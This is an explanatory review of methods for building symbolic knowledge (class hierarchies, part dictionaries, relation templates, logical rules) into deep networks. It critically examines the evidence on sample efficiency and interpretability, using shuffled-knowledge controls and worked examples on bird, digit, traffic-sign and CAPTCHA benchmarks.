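# Building symbolic human knowledge into deep networks: methods, and the evidence on training data and interpretability

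## Background: kinds of knowledge, where it enters a network, and what is claimed for it

A deep neural network that recognises objects in photographs normally learns everything it uses from thousands of pictures labelled with the right answer. The people who set up such a task usually know more than the labels record. A birdwatcher, for example, knows that a red-winged blackbird is more closely related to a grackle than to a gull, that it has a pointed bill, and that the male has a red patch on each shoulder. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to build such knowledge into networks in symbolic form, meaning a discrete, readable form such as a tree of classes or a logical rule.

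The field goes by several names. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as learning from two separate sources, data and prior knowledge, where the knowledge exists before training and enters through an explicit step. *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2022) covers much of the same material, and a large, overlapping community calls its work "neurosymbolic AI". Under all these names, researchers often promise that the network will need fewer labelled examples and that people will understand it better.

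### How a neural classifier learns

A classifier takes an input $x$, here a photograph stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a probability for each possible class. It does this in layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, sums them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The numbers passed between layers are the network's features, which are learned in training rather than designed by hand. *Bird Species Categorization Using Pose Normalized Deep Convolutional Nets* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) describes the eight layers of its bird classifier as a progression from low-level to high-level features. The later layers capture larger structures, such as body parts that change shape, and keep less information about their position in the image.

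The last layer gives one score $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training then requires a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where the label $y$ is the number of the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the correct species a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\theta$ is all the weights together and $\eta$ is the step size. Training repeats this many thousands of times over small batches of pictures.

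The loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct class, so it penalizes mistaking a blackbird for a grackle as much as mistaking it for a gull, provided that probability is the same in both cases. Nor does the label indicate that birds have wings. The standard bird benchmark, CUB-200-2011, has 11,788 images of 200 species, or about 59 per species before any are set aside for testing. With so few examples, supplying knowledge directly is an appealing alternative to making the network learn it from the images.

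### What people can write down

The blackbird can illustrate the main forms of symbolic knowledge. A class hierarchy places it under blackbirds, then songbirds, then birds. A semantic dictionary lists an object's parts and the simple shapes that make them up (a head, two wings, a bill shaped like a cone). A relation template records how the parts usually fit together, with the bill at the front of the head. A definition or field-guide entry describes the species in a sentence. Concepts are single properties with human names, such as "red shoulder patch", which a network can learn to predict one by one. A logical rule, or constraint, links such properties to one another or to the class, as in "if the bird has a red shoulder patch, it is not a gull".

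Knowledge of this kind is less solid than it looks. Cui and colleagues separate scientific knowledge, such as Newton's laws, from experiential knowledge, which people gather by long observation and which can be uncertain, imprecise or ambiguous. Everything in the blackbird list is experiential. One of the sample rules that von Rueden and colleagues quote from the literature reads

$$\text{FLY}(x) \wedge \text{LAYEGGS}(x) \Rightarrow \text{BIRD}(x)$$

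and every butterfly breaks it. The female red-winged blackbird is streaky brown with no bright red patch, so the obvious rule about the species fails for roughly half its members.

### Four places where knowledge can enter

Von Rueden and colleagues sort the methods into four groups, according to which part of the learning process the knowledge changes. Cui and colleagues use nearly the same four groups under different names. *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) has only three, which are changes to the input, the loss and the model.

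Knowledge can go into the training data. A simulator can render birds in poses that the photographs lack, or each photograph can carry extra labels from the class hierarchy. Cui and colleagues recommend this where data are scarce, because generated examples usually cost less than human annotation.

Knowledge can also shape the architecture, which fixes the range of functions the network can represent (the "hypothesis set", in the taxonomy's terms). Every convolutional network contains some knowledge in this sense, because it is built on the assumption that a bird remains the same bird when it moves across the picture. More explicit designs reserve one unit for each named concept, or arrange the connections to match a set of rules, as the earliest rule-based networks did.

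The loss offers another way in. Von Rueden and colleagues write the general recipe as

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \Big( \lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i) \Big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $L$ is the ordinary loss on labelled examples, and $R$ is a regulariser, a term that discourages overly complex solutions. $L_k$ measures how badly the outputs violate the knowledge, and the $\lambda$ values set the weight of each part. Suppose the network gives "red shoulder patch" a probability of 0.9 and "gull" a probability of 0.6. A simple penalty for breaking the rule above is their product, 0.54, which gradient descent will reduce. $L_k$ uses no labels, so unlabelled photographs can contribute to it.

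Finally, knowledge can serve as a check on the network's output. The weights stay the same, and a separate step discards, flags or adjusts any prediction that contradicts that knowledge.

The choice of place matters most when the knowledge is wrong, because enough data can override a misleading penalty but cannot restore an action that the network is unable to take. Cui and colleagues call integration through the architecture "hard" and the other routes "soft". *The Mechanism Matters* (Syed, 2026) tests a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from reward. The program had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a toy grid world, using a small graph of facts such as "key opens door". In the hard version, the graph switched off actions that it marked as pointless. In the soft version, it only added a small bonus for progress. A complete and correct graph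 blocked none of the essential actions. With one of the three critical facts missing, the hard version blocked 28.6% of the opportunities to take those actions, and with corrupted facts it blocked 81.6%. With equally corrupted facts, the soft version learned about as well as a program with no graph.

### Fewer examples: the learning curve

A learning curve plots a network's accuracy on new pictures against the number of labelled pictures used to train it, for example 5, 10, 20 and 30 per species, with the network trained afresh each time. Sample efficiency is how few labelled examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy, so the horizontal gap between two curves shows the difference in sample efficiency. If the plain network reaches 70% with 20 pictures per species and the informed one gets there with 10, the knowledge has halved the labelling needed for that accuracy. A vertical gap is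 harder to interpret because two points of accuracy can correspond to a large saving in labels where the curve is flat and almost none where it is steep.

Networks trained with and without added knowledge often reach the same accuracy once they have enough labels. If the labels would eventually have taught the network the same thing, the knowledge helps early on, but its advantage shrinks as labels accumulate. Many papers report only a single accuracy figure, measured after training on the full training set, which can neither confirm nor refute a claim about sample efficiency.

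Supplying the knowledge also takes work. For the CUB pictures, somebody had to mark the positions of 15 body points. A method that relies on such marks may need fewer pictures but more work on each one. Formulas for the amount of data that knowledge can save generally leave out this work.

### Readable, faithful, correctable

"Interpretable" covers at least three different properties: an explanation can be readable, faithful or correctable. Suppose a classifier answers "red-winged blackbird" and gives the reason "red shoulder patch, black body". This explanation is readable because any birdwatcher can understand it. It is faithful if it reports what the model actually computed. It might not be, because the species lives in marshes and the network may have based its answer on the reeds in the background. The explanation is correctable if a person can act on it. For example, the birdwatcher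 notices that the "patch" is a red leaf and deletes it from the list, and the model revises its answer.

An explanation can easily have one of these properties and lack another. A long list of weights, for example, is perfectly faithful but unreadable. Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* that researchers can test whether explanations help people at a task, but that an explanation which makes a model seem more understandable need not be correct. Researchers rarely have a true answer to compare it with, because the model's actual reasons are unknown. Beckh, Müller and colleagues hope that built-in knowledge will make the model work in a way that people can follow, which is reasonable but needs to be tested separately.

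Recent papers separate these properties more clearly. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) treats explanation (from system to user) and guidance (from user to system) as separate channels. However, *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning and found few that involved human subjects, so most claims that people understand these models better are based on how the explanation looks.

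### What the knowledge now has to beat

Von Rueden and colleagues list the original, practical motives: a lack of training data, the need for models to respect natural laws or safety rules, and a growing need for models that people can interpret. The claims have hardly changed since. Chiatti and colleagues also point to settings with little data, and describe substantial improvements in data efficiency over "purely neural baselines".

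The neural baseline, however, has changed a great deal. Much early work compared an informed network with the same network trained from random weights. On the CUB bird dataset, that baseline is so weak that almost any sensible hint would improve on it. Branson and colleagues found that one network reached 10.9% accuracy when trained from random weights and 57.0% when first pretrained on ImageNet, a general collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs.

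Pretraining helped more on some datasets than on others. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that pretraining beat random initial weights in 189 of 192 combinations of model and dataset, but by very little on the datasets of car models (93.3% against 92.7%) and aircraft (89.0% against 88.8%). General data help most where they already cover the subject, as ImageNet does for birds, with 59 classes.

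By 2026 the default comparison is with a pretrained model far larger than those. The way to use one that takes the least compute is a linear probe, which *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes as freezing the whole pretrained network and training only a single new layer on top. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) did this with a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned from images without human labels. It reached 92.4% accuracy on the CUB birds without a class tree, a list of parts or rules. That figure comes from the full training set, so it does not directly measure performance with five pictures per species. Still, anyone proposing a method that supplies general facts about birds must now show that those facts add something to features that already separate the species this well.

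The same frozen model has more room for improvement on traffic signs. It scored 87.5% on the German benchmark GTSRB, while a rival trained on images paired with text scored 94.8%. Siméoni and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning printed characters without text. A sign's meaning is a convention that somebody wrote down, so symbolic knowledge seems more likely to help with tasks of this sort than with recognizing common animals.

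### Why a gain needs a shuffled control

Suppose an informed network does beat a strong baseline. The knowledge may still not be the cause. Adding a class tree or a graph of facts also adds loss terms, removes connections or injects extra numbers, and any of these can help by itself, for example by making it harder for the network to memorise its training set. The remedy is a shuffled-knowledge control: replace the true knowledge with scrambled or random knowledge of the same form, and train again. With $A$ for accuracy, the gain then splits in two:

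$$A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{shuffled}}) + (A_{\text{shuffled}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

Only the first bracket belongs to the content of the knowledge. The other belongs to its form.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran this comparison on language models that receive facts from a knowledge base along with each sentence. They replaced the matching facts with randomly drawn ones, and then with plain random noise. Some of their F1 scores (a measure that combines missed items with false alarms) look like this:

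| Method and task | No added knowledge | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, financial terms | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| ERNIE, entity types | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |

ERNIE's entire gain of 1.77 points remains when the facts are random. The scores without added knowledge come from the papers that introduced the methods, so the second bracketed figure may partly reflect differences in set-up, but these don't affect the comparison between matching and random facts. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern across 12 datasets.

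In a similar test from biology, *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) took 15 networks whose connections follow known biological pathways (groups of genes that work together) and rewired them at random with equally few connections. The random versions did as well in 12 cases and better in three. The comparison is also relevant to interpretability. Of the 100 features that one pathway network ranked highest, 21 had known links to tumours, compared with 20 for its randomly rewired version. Without that comparison, a reader would have taken the 21 links as evidence that the built-in biology was at work.

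Some controls show that the content of the knowledge matters. When Syed shuffled the graph in the hard version of the grid world, the area under the learning curve fell from 0.69 to 0.34, compared with 0.39 with no graph. *DeePathNet* (2024) reports mixed results. True pathways beat random ones at distinguishing breast cancer subtypes, and when samples were few, but made little difference to predictions of drug response.

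The way knowledge is shuffled also affects what a control tests. *KnowsTFM* (2026) reports a tie between a medical knowledge graph and a random graph of equal density, but warns that an earlier step had already selected the relevant genes, so the control tested only the links between them. A single random draw is not enough either. In *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021), the best of ten random class trees matched the real tree on F1, while the worst clearly hurt performance. Results can also depend on the measure. In *Making Better Mistakes* (2019), compared with networks trained with the real class tree, those trained with a random one did much worse on measures of how far off their mistakes were, but at several settings they made fewer mistakes overall.

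## Objects described by their parts: semantic dictionaries and relation templates

A piece of knowledge has to be written in a form that a program can use before anyone can test its worth by shuffling it. For visible objects, the obvious form is a list of parts. For example, a car has wheels and windows, a wheel is a circle, and the wheels sit below the windows. Such a list forms a tree of parts, with "wheel" under "car", rather than a tree of classes, with "car" under "vehicle".

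Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge-guided Semantic Computing Network*, built a working recogniser from this idea. It combines a tree of parts designed by people with an ordinary trained network by adding their scores. Shi and colleagues claim faster learning, fewer training samples and better interpretability. The tree's maximum contribution to an answer can be calculated from their formulas, and it is rather small. The formulas and results below come from the 2018 paper; Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) published a journal version under the same title.

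### From strokes to a digit

The tree starts from a semantic dictionary, in which the simple shapes at the bottom are called primitives. For a 50 km/h traffic sign, the middle levels hold a red ring, a five and a zero, and the primitives are arcs, lines and colours.

The version for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, uses only three types of primitive (closed contours, straight lines and arcs). A program thins the strokes of a digit to a skeleton, finds and removes any closed contours, such as the loops in 0, 6, 8 and 9, and then searches what is left for lines and arcs. It keeps the two most typical primitives of each type and records their properties, such as end points, length and angle.

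The program then fills in a relation table, a list of yes-or-no facts about how the primitives relate to each other. For digits, the table has 127 entries: 8 about whether two primitives intersect, 95 about distance, 13 about position (above, below, left, right) and 11 about angle. The designers chose the cut-offs, such as how far apart two points must be to count as distant. The result is a vector $R$ of 127 ones and zeros.

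Each class $j$ has a relation template $T_j$, which counts how many of its training images show each relation. To compare a new image with the template, the program computes

$$d_j = \frac{T_j \cdot R}{\|T_j\|_1}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the counts in the template, so $d_j$ is the share of those counts that belong to relations found in the new image. Suppose the template for the digit 6 has only three relations, and that in 100 sixes "arc meets loop" occurs 90 times, "loop lies below arc" 85 times and "line lies left of arc" 25 times. A new image with the first two relations but not the third scores (90 + 85) / 200, or 0.875. The softmax function turns the ten values of $d_j$ into probabilities $p_j$, and the tree predicts the digit with the highest probability.

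On its own, the tree was right 63% of the time on both MNIST and the GTSRB traffic signs. This is far better than guessing, but well below the linear probe of Siméoni and colleagues on the same signs. The matching formula may partly explain the low accuracy. It adds credit for each relation in the template but does not penalize extra ones, so an image that showed all 127 relations would match every digit perfectly. A relation that most digits share also counts as much as one found only in sixes.

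The tree's templates are tallies of labelled training images, although Shi and colleagues describe the tree as pre-defined and say that it needs no training. Their claim is true only in the sense that the tree needs no gradient descent. Humans choose only the primitives, relations and cut-offs.

To cover what people cannot describe, Shi and colleagues added a capsule network, a design that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) introduced in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. A capsule is a group of units that together output a vector. The vector's length stands for the probability that some object or part is present, and its direction for properties such as pose. Capsules for parts predict the properties of whole objects, and an object's capsule becomes active when several of these predictions agree. The capsule network therefore has a part-whole structure of its own, which it learns from data.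 If $q_j$ is its output for class $j$, the final score is

$$o_j = 0.6\,p_j + 0.4\,q_j$$

### How far the tree can move the answer

The tree has the larger weight, 0.6, but its influence is limited because $d_j$ always lies between 0 and 1, and a softmax over such a narrow range gives nearly equal probabilities. The tree's output is most decisive when one class matches perfectly ($d = 1$) and the rest do not match at all ($d = 0$). With $N$ classes, the matching class then gets a probability of $e/(e + N - 1)$ and each of the others gets $1/(e + N - 1)$.

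| | Digits (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability the tree can give | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Largest gap between two classes | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| The same gap after weighting by 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Capsule-network lead that the tree cannot overturn | 0.22 | 0.06 |

In practice the gaps should be smaller still, because digits share many relations. If the six in the example scores 0.875 and the other nine digits 0.6 each, the tree gives the six a probability of 0.128 and each of the others 0.097. After weighting, the six leads by 0.018. The capsule network's outputs run from 0 to 1, so even with its smaller weight it can put a class ahead by up to 0.4. Multiplying $d_j$ by a constant such as 20 before the softmax would remove the limit on the tree's lead, but the published formula has no such constant. Unless the program differed from the formula, the tree can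 determine the result only when the capsule network scores the leading classes almost equally.

This also weakens the claim about interpretability. A person can read the tree's reasons ("a loop below an arc"), but they do not faithfully explain the answer, because the capsule network mostly decided it. Shi and colleagues suggest that the tree and the capsule network divide the work. They report that many of the feature maps for a digit 6 in the capsule network's first layer went blank once the tree was attached, and they interpret the remaining maps as the image minus its primitives. However, the tree contributes only ten nearly equal numbers per image, with no information about where the strokes are, and it is hard to see how those numbers could teach the network which strokes to ignore.

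### Where the small-data gain could come from

The results on smaller training sets still need an explanation. When Shi and colleagues cut the MNIST training set from 10,000 images to 2,000, the capsule network's accuracy fell sharply, while the combined network's barely changed. With half of the GTSRB traffic-sign images, the combined network was ahead by almost 10%. These sets were small by the standards of 2018 but not by today's. They still had about 200 images per digit and 400 per sign, so the results do not show how well the combined network learns from five or ten examples per class.

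The tree's votes alone could have produced the 10% gain on signs only if the capsule network was wrong by a margin of less than 0.06 on about one test image in ten and the tree was right on those same images. This is possible, but the two systems also differed in ways unrelated to the content of the templates.

One is size. The blank feature maps suggested that the combined network had more filters than it needed, so Shi and colleagues shrank its capsule part. In the small-data tests, they compared a version with a quarter of the filters for digits and an eighth for signs to a full-size capsule network. Smaller networks have fewer weights with which to memorise a small training set. On the full training sets, the combined network won every comparison between networks of equal size, but it also did best there after shrinking. A more natural comparison for the small-data tests would have been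 a capsule network cut to the same size and trained on the same 2,000 digits.

The training loss also differed. Both systems incur a penalty of $\max(0,\ 0.9 - \text{score})^2$ for the correct class. A plain capsule network can eliminate this penalty by raising its output to 0.9. In the combined network, the correct class's score cannot exceed $0.6 \times 0.23 + 0.4 \times 1$, or about 0.54, so the penalty never reaches zero and every image continues to affect the weight updates throughout training. This would happen with any templates, including scrambled ones.

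Shi and colleagues also multiply the whole loss by a factor meant to express the tree's guidance. This factor depends on how the tree's loss compares with the capsule network's. The tree's loss on digits cannot fall below about 0.45, because its probabilities never exceed 0.23. Once the capsule network's loss has dropped below 0.3, the factor exceeds 0.999 whatever the templates contain. Taken literally, the formula also rewards a capsule network for doing far worse than the tree, by assigning it almost no loss.

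Shi and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the templates for each reduced training set. If they used templates from the full set, the combined network had indirect access to labels that the comparison network did not have.

A control with shuffled templates would separate these explanations and would be easy to run. One could give each digit another digit's template, such as the template for 6 to the digit 2, or set every $p_j$ to 0.1, then retrain with the same loss and number of filters. Shi and colleagues report no such control, and their small-data tests have only one baseline, the full-size capsule network. The experiments therefore show that the method as a whole did better than that baseline, but they give little reason to attribute the improvement to the knowledge about strokes.

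### What the attack figures measure

The most striking numbers concern adversarial images, which somebody has altered slightly in order to fool a network. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises a network's loss: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. The basic iterative method does this in several smaller steps, in this case two. The accuracies on MNIST, in per cent, include these:

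| Attack | Convolutional network | Capsule network | Combined network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, ε = 0.1 | 89.13 | 96.80 | 98.21 |
| One step, ε = 0.3 | 14.62 | 42.17 | 92.64 |
| Two steps, ε = 0.1 | 21.81 | 79.39 | 96.74 |
| Two steps, ε = 0.3 | 0.61 | 7.25 | 83.05 |

The combined network was trained on only 5,000 images, and the capsule network on 60,000. But Shi and colleagues do not say which network's gradient the formula uses. This matters because images designed to fool one network often fail to fool another.

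The tree gets only 63% of unaltered digits right and cannot overturn a clear error by the capsule part, so the capsule part must have withstood the attack on most images for the combined network to reach 83%. Yet the separate capsule network fell to 7%. Most likely, the attack targeted a different network from the combined one. If so, the images transferred poorly, and an attacker who computed the gradient through the combined network's own capsule part might do much better. The advantage was smaller on traffic signs, where the combined network scored 33.66% under the strongest attack and the capsule network 29.93%.

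### Templates with alternatives

Shi and colleagues built on earlier systems that handled parts with more care. Their own method has one template per class, so it averages sevens with a crossbar and sevens without one into a single blurred description. And-Or templates, which Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues developed, keep such variants apart. An And node lists parts that must all be present, and an Or node lists alternatives of which one is enough. A seven is then a top stroke and a slanted stroke and, as the last part, either a crossbar or nothing. In the usual way of scoring an image, each And node adds up its parts, along with a term for how well they are arranged, and each Or node takes its best alternative:

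$$S_{\text{And}} = \sum_i S_i + S_{\text{layout}}, \qquad S_{\text{Or}} = \max_i S_i$$

A template with three Or nodes, each with four options, covers 64 versions of an object using only 12 stored pieces. Shi and colleagues note that these templates use probabilistic methods to learn how objects are composed. People specify that objects consist of parts and alternatives, and the method learns the specific parts and alternatives from images.

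The recursive cortical network, which Dileep George and colleagues at the company Vicarious published in *Science* in 2017, divides the work in the same way. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* describes its contour hierarchy as alternating layers of features and pools. A feature combines parts, much like an And node, and a pool lets a part shift, grow or rotate slightly, much like an Or node. Lateral connections between pools keep neighbouring choices compatible, so that the two halves of a stroke stay joined. A separate component handles surface properties such as colour and texture.

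George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, trace these assumptions to the visual cortex and to regularities of the world, such as that outlines continue smoothly more often than they turn sharp corners. They also stress feedback from whole to part. The strokes of "un" written close together can look locally like an "m", and only the rest of the word shows which reading is right. Vicarious calls this built-in structure "scaffolding". It doesn't include descriptions of particular letters, such as "an A has two slanted strokes and a crossbar".

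### Letters learned from clean fonts

A simpler model from the same group, described in *Generative Shape Models* (Lou, Kansky and colleagues, 2016), shows how such a system learns a letter. It starts with a clean image of the letter in some font, detects edges in 16 orientations, and keeps a sparse set of them as landmarks. Each landmark can move within a small window, and elastic links tie it to its neighbours along the outline and to some distant landmarks. If any link stretches beyond a fixed limit, the model rejects the match. The model can therefore recognise many bent and slanted "E"s from one clean example. To read a word, it proposes letters all over the image, and a second component picks the most plausible sequence.

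Lou and colleagues selected 776 letter images that could represent most of the 25,584 available from 492 fonts. They added 630 photographs of words to train the system's second component. With these 1,406 images, the system correctly read 86.2% of the words in the ICDAR benchmark of photographs, compared with 84.3% for Google's PhotoOCR, which was trained on 7.9 million images.

This is much stronger evidence of sample efficiency than anything in the semantic computing network, although the ratio overstates the saving. A rendered font takes almost no work to produce and comes already labeled, so the two totals do not count the same kind of work. The figure of 1,406 also excludes the Wikipedia text that supplied the language model's statistics on letter sequences and word frequencies. Without a language model, performance fell by about 15%, compared with more than 40% for PhotoOCR. The comparison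 is also between whole systems, so it cannot show how much the elastic links contributed.

The model's explanations are also more faithful, because it recognises each letter by finding the outline it gives as the explanation. Lou and colleagues could lay these outlines over the images the model failed on and see the cause, such as over-exposure that had wiped out the edges. The model also failed on blurred images and handwriting.

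George reports in *A generative model for vision* that the recursive cortical network did better than deep networks on a scene-text benchmark with 300 times less data. Its best-known test was on text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to tell people from programs. According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), it trained for this task on clean letters from representative fonts, while convolutional networks needed large sets of distorted examples. Jefferson Public Radio (2017) quotes success rates of 66.6% on reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo and 57.1% on PayPal. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA scheme broken when a program can solve it 1% of the time.

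### What learned solvers did a year later

At that time the rival to beat was a convolutional solver that needed about 2.3 million labelled CAPTCHAs. Ye, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver*, brought the number down to 500 per scheme. One network learned to imitate the target scheme closely enough that a second network could rarely tell real images from fakes. The imitator then produced 200,000 labelled examples, on which Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional solver, and they fine-tuned it on the 500 real ones. Their comparison includes three of the schemes above:

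| Scheme | Recursive cortical network | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | 57.1% | 92.4% |
| reCAPTCHA (2011) | 66.6% | 87.4% |
| Yahoo (2016) | 57.4% | 63% |

The test images sometimes differed, because many of the schemes were obsolete and Ye and colleagues had to rely on public datasets and CAPTCHA generators. Even so, the gaps on PayPal and reCAPTCHA are large. One person can label 500 CAPTCHAs in under two hours, so needing fewer labels was no longer much of a practical advantage.

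A person still had to specify which tricks a scheme used, such as occluding lines, overlapping letters or rotation by up to 30 degrees. This knowledge now entered through the training data instead of the architecture. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) equates the two approaches in its title. Knowledge supplied through data can also be inadequate. Ye and colleagues could not imitate Google's fonts and distortions well, and their solver had a success rate of only 3% on that scheme.

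The recursive cortical network may keep an advantage in conditions that were absent from training. George and colleagues report that unfamiliar kinds of noise hurt a convolutional network much more than they hurt the recursive cortical network, and that the same model can separate overlapping objects and fill in hidden edges without training for each task. They concede that a unified model can perform worse, at least in the short term, than one optimised for a single task.

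Recent work on CAPTCHAs starts from large pretrained models. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) fine-tunes general vision-language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to solve interactive puzzles. Adding more CAPTCHA data eventually stopped improving the smaller model. The remaining failures include misidentified icons and objects in picture grids. Such images are harder for any method that relies on strokes.

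### Why photographs resisted

Letters are unusually well suited to description by parts. Lou and colleagues point out that local details can distinguish a dog from a cat, whereas the curve at the bottom of an O also appears in G, U and Q, so a letter can be identified only by its whole arrangement. A written description can capture that arrangement well, although it describes details such as fur badly.

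The method was already hard to apply to traffic signs, where Shi and colleagues had to correct the lighting, separate the colours and match stored symbols. Their dictionary for signs has three shapes, three colours and 43 internal symbols, such as bicycles and pedestrians. Since GTSRB has only 43 classes, describing a sign by its parts in this way is close to storing a picture of each sign, and the tree still scored only 63%.

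A photograph of a bird is harder at every step. Thinning works on pen strokes, but the edges in a photograph also come from feathers, shadows and twigs. The bill may be to the left or right of the head, so a table of left and right relations changes when the bird turns round. Errors also accumulate. If a program finds each of five parts with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, it finds all five only 59% of the time. The number of possible relations grows with the square of the number of primitives. The six primitives that the method keeps for a digit form 15 pairs, while the 49 in the sign dictionary form 1,176, and somebody must decide which of these matter and where to set the cut-offs.

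Shi and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that they added a trained network because objects vary in posture, backgrounds can be extremely complicated, and what people can write down is limited. They left ImageNet for future work.

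## Class hierarchies in labels, losses and learned features

A class hierarchy avoids the problem that made part lists so hard to use on photographs, because it describes how labels are related and no program has to find anything in the picture. A husky is a dog in any pose or light, and a program can look that up from the label "husky". Such hierarchies already exist for many subjects. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns under more general ones, and biologists maintain classifications of living things. Connecting a dataset to one of these hierarchies takes some work for each class but none for each image.

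The main argument for using class hierarchies concerns the kind of mistakes that networks make. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues) compared well-known ImageNet networks from several years. The later networks made far fewer mistakes, but the average severity of a mistake, measured by how far up the hierarchy one must go from the wrong class to reach an ancestor it shares with the right one, had hardly changed. Severe mistakes, such as labelling a husky as a truck, became rarer only because mistakes of all kinds did.

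### Two ways to put a tree into the training loss

Hierarchical cross-entropy, one of two methods that Bertinetto and colleagues proposed, splits the probability of a class into a chain of choices. If $C^{(0)}$ is the class, $C^{(1)}$ its parent and so on up to the root $C^{(h)}$, then

$$p(C) = \prod_{l=0}^{h-1} p\big(C^{(l)} \mid C^{(l+1)}\big)$$

Each factor is the total probability of all classes under a node, divided by the total under its parent, so any ordinary classifier can supply it. The loss then gives each choice its own weight:

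$$L_{\text{HXE}} = -\sum_{l=0}^{h-1} \lambda\big(C^{(l)}\big) \log p\big(C^{(l)} \mid C^{(l+1)}\big), \qquad \lambda(C) = e^{-\alpha\,\text{depth}(C)}$$

When $\alpha = 0$, every weight is 1 and the sum is the ordinary cross-entropy. A larger $\alpha$ puts less weight on the fine distinctions near the bottom of the tree.

Tree-based soft labels, the other method, leave the loss alone and change the target. The usual target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A soft label gives some of that 1 to the relatives of the correct class $C$:

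$$y_A(C) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, d(A,C)}}{\sum_B e^{-\beta\, d(B,C)}}$$

Here $d(A,C)$ is the height of the lowest ancestor that $A$ and $C$ share, divided by the height of the whole tree. At $\beta = 30$ the target is almost the usual one-hot label, and at $\beta = 4$ related classes get a noticeable share of the probability.

Suppose a tree has four classes, with husky and beagle under "dog", and truck and car under "vehicle". The picture shows a husky. Two networks both give the husky a probability of 0.30, but they put the rest in different places:

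| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Husky (correct) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Beagle | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Car | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Hierarchical cross-entropy, α = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Loss with soft labels, β = 4 | 1.18 | 1.43 |

Network A assigns a probability of 0.90 to dog and 0.33 to husky, given dog. Network B assigns 0.35 to dog and 0.86 to husky, given dog. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the choice between dog and vehicle has a weight of 0.61 and the choice between breeds has a weight of 0.37, so network B incurs the larger loss. The soft label for this picture, which is 0.85 husky, 0.12 beagle and 0.016 each for truck and car, also gives network A the lower loss.

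### Milder mistakes, and more of them

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both methods on tieredImageNet-H, a version of ImageNet with 608 classes in a tree 13 levels high. They used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong.

| Training | Top-1 error | Severity per mistake | Average distance, all images | Average distance, 20 best guesses |
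|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 | 7.05 |
| Hierarchical, α = 0.2 | 32.31% | 6.87 | 2.22 | 6.89 |
| Hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 | 6.14 |
| Soft labels, β = 30 | 31.72% | 6.98 | 2.21 | 7.04 |
| Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 | 6.26 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the average mistake is milder, but the network makes many more mistakes. The fourth column counts a correct answer as a distance of zero, so it equals the error rate multiplied by the severity. This average distance is larger with the hierarchical loss than with ordinary training. The figures are the same as if the network had kept all its old mistakes and added 5.7 new ones per hundred images, with an average height of 4.4.

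Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, counted the mistakes at each height of the tree. They found that networks trained with strong settings made about as many severe mistakes as an ordinary network and many more mild ones. Since the severity score divides by the number of mistakes, a network can improve it by getting easy pictures slightly wrong.

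The drop in accuracy is not surprising, given the weights. For a class at the bottom of a 13-level tree, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the last distinction about 1/400 of the weight of the first, so mistaking one dog breed for another adds little to the training loss.

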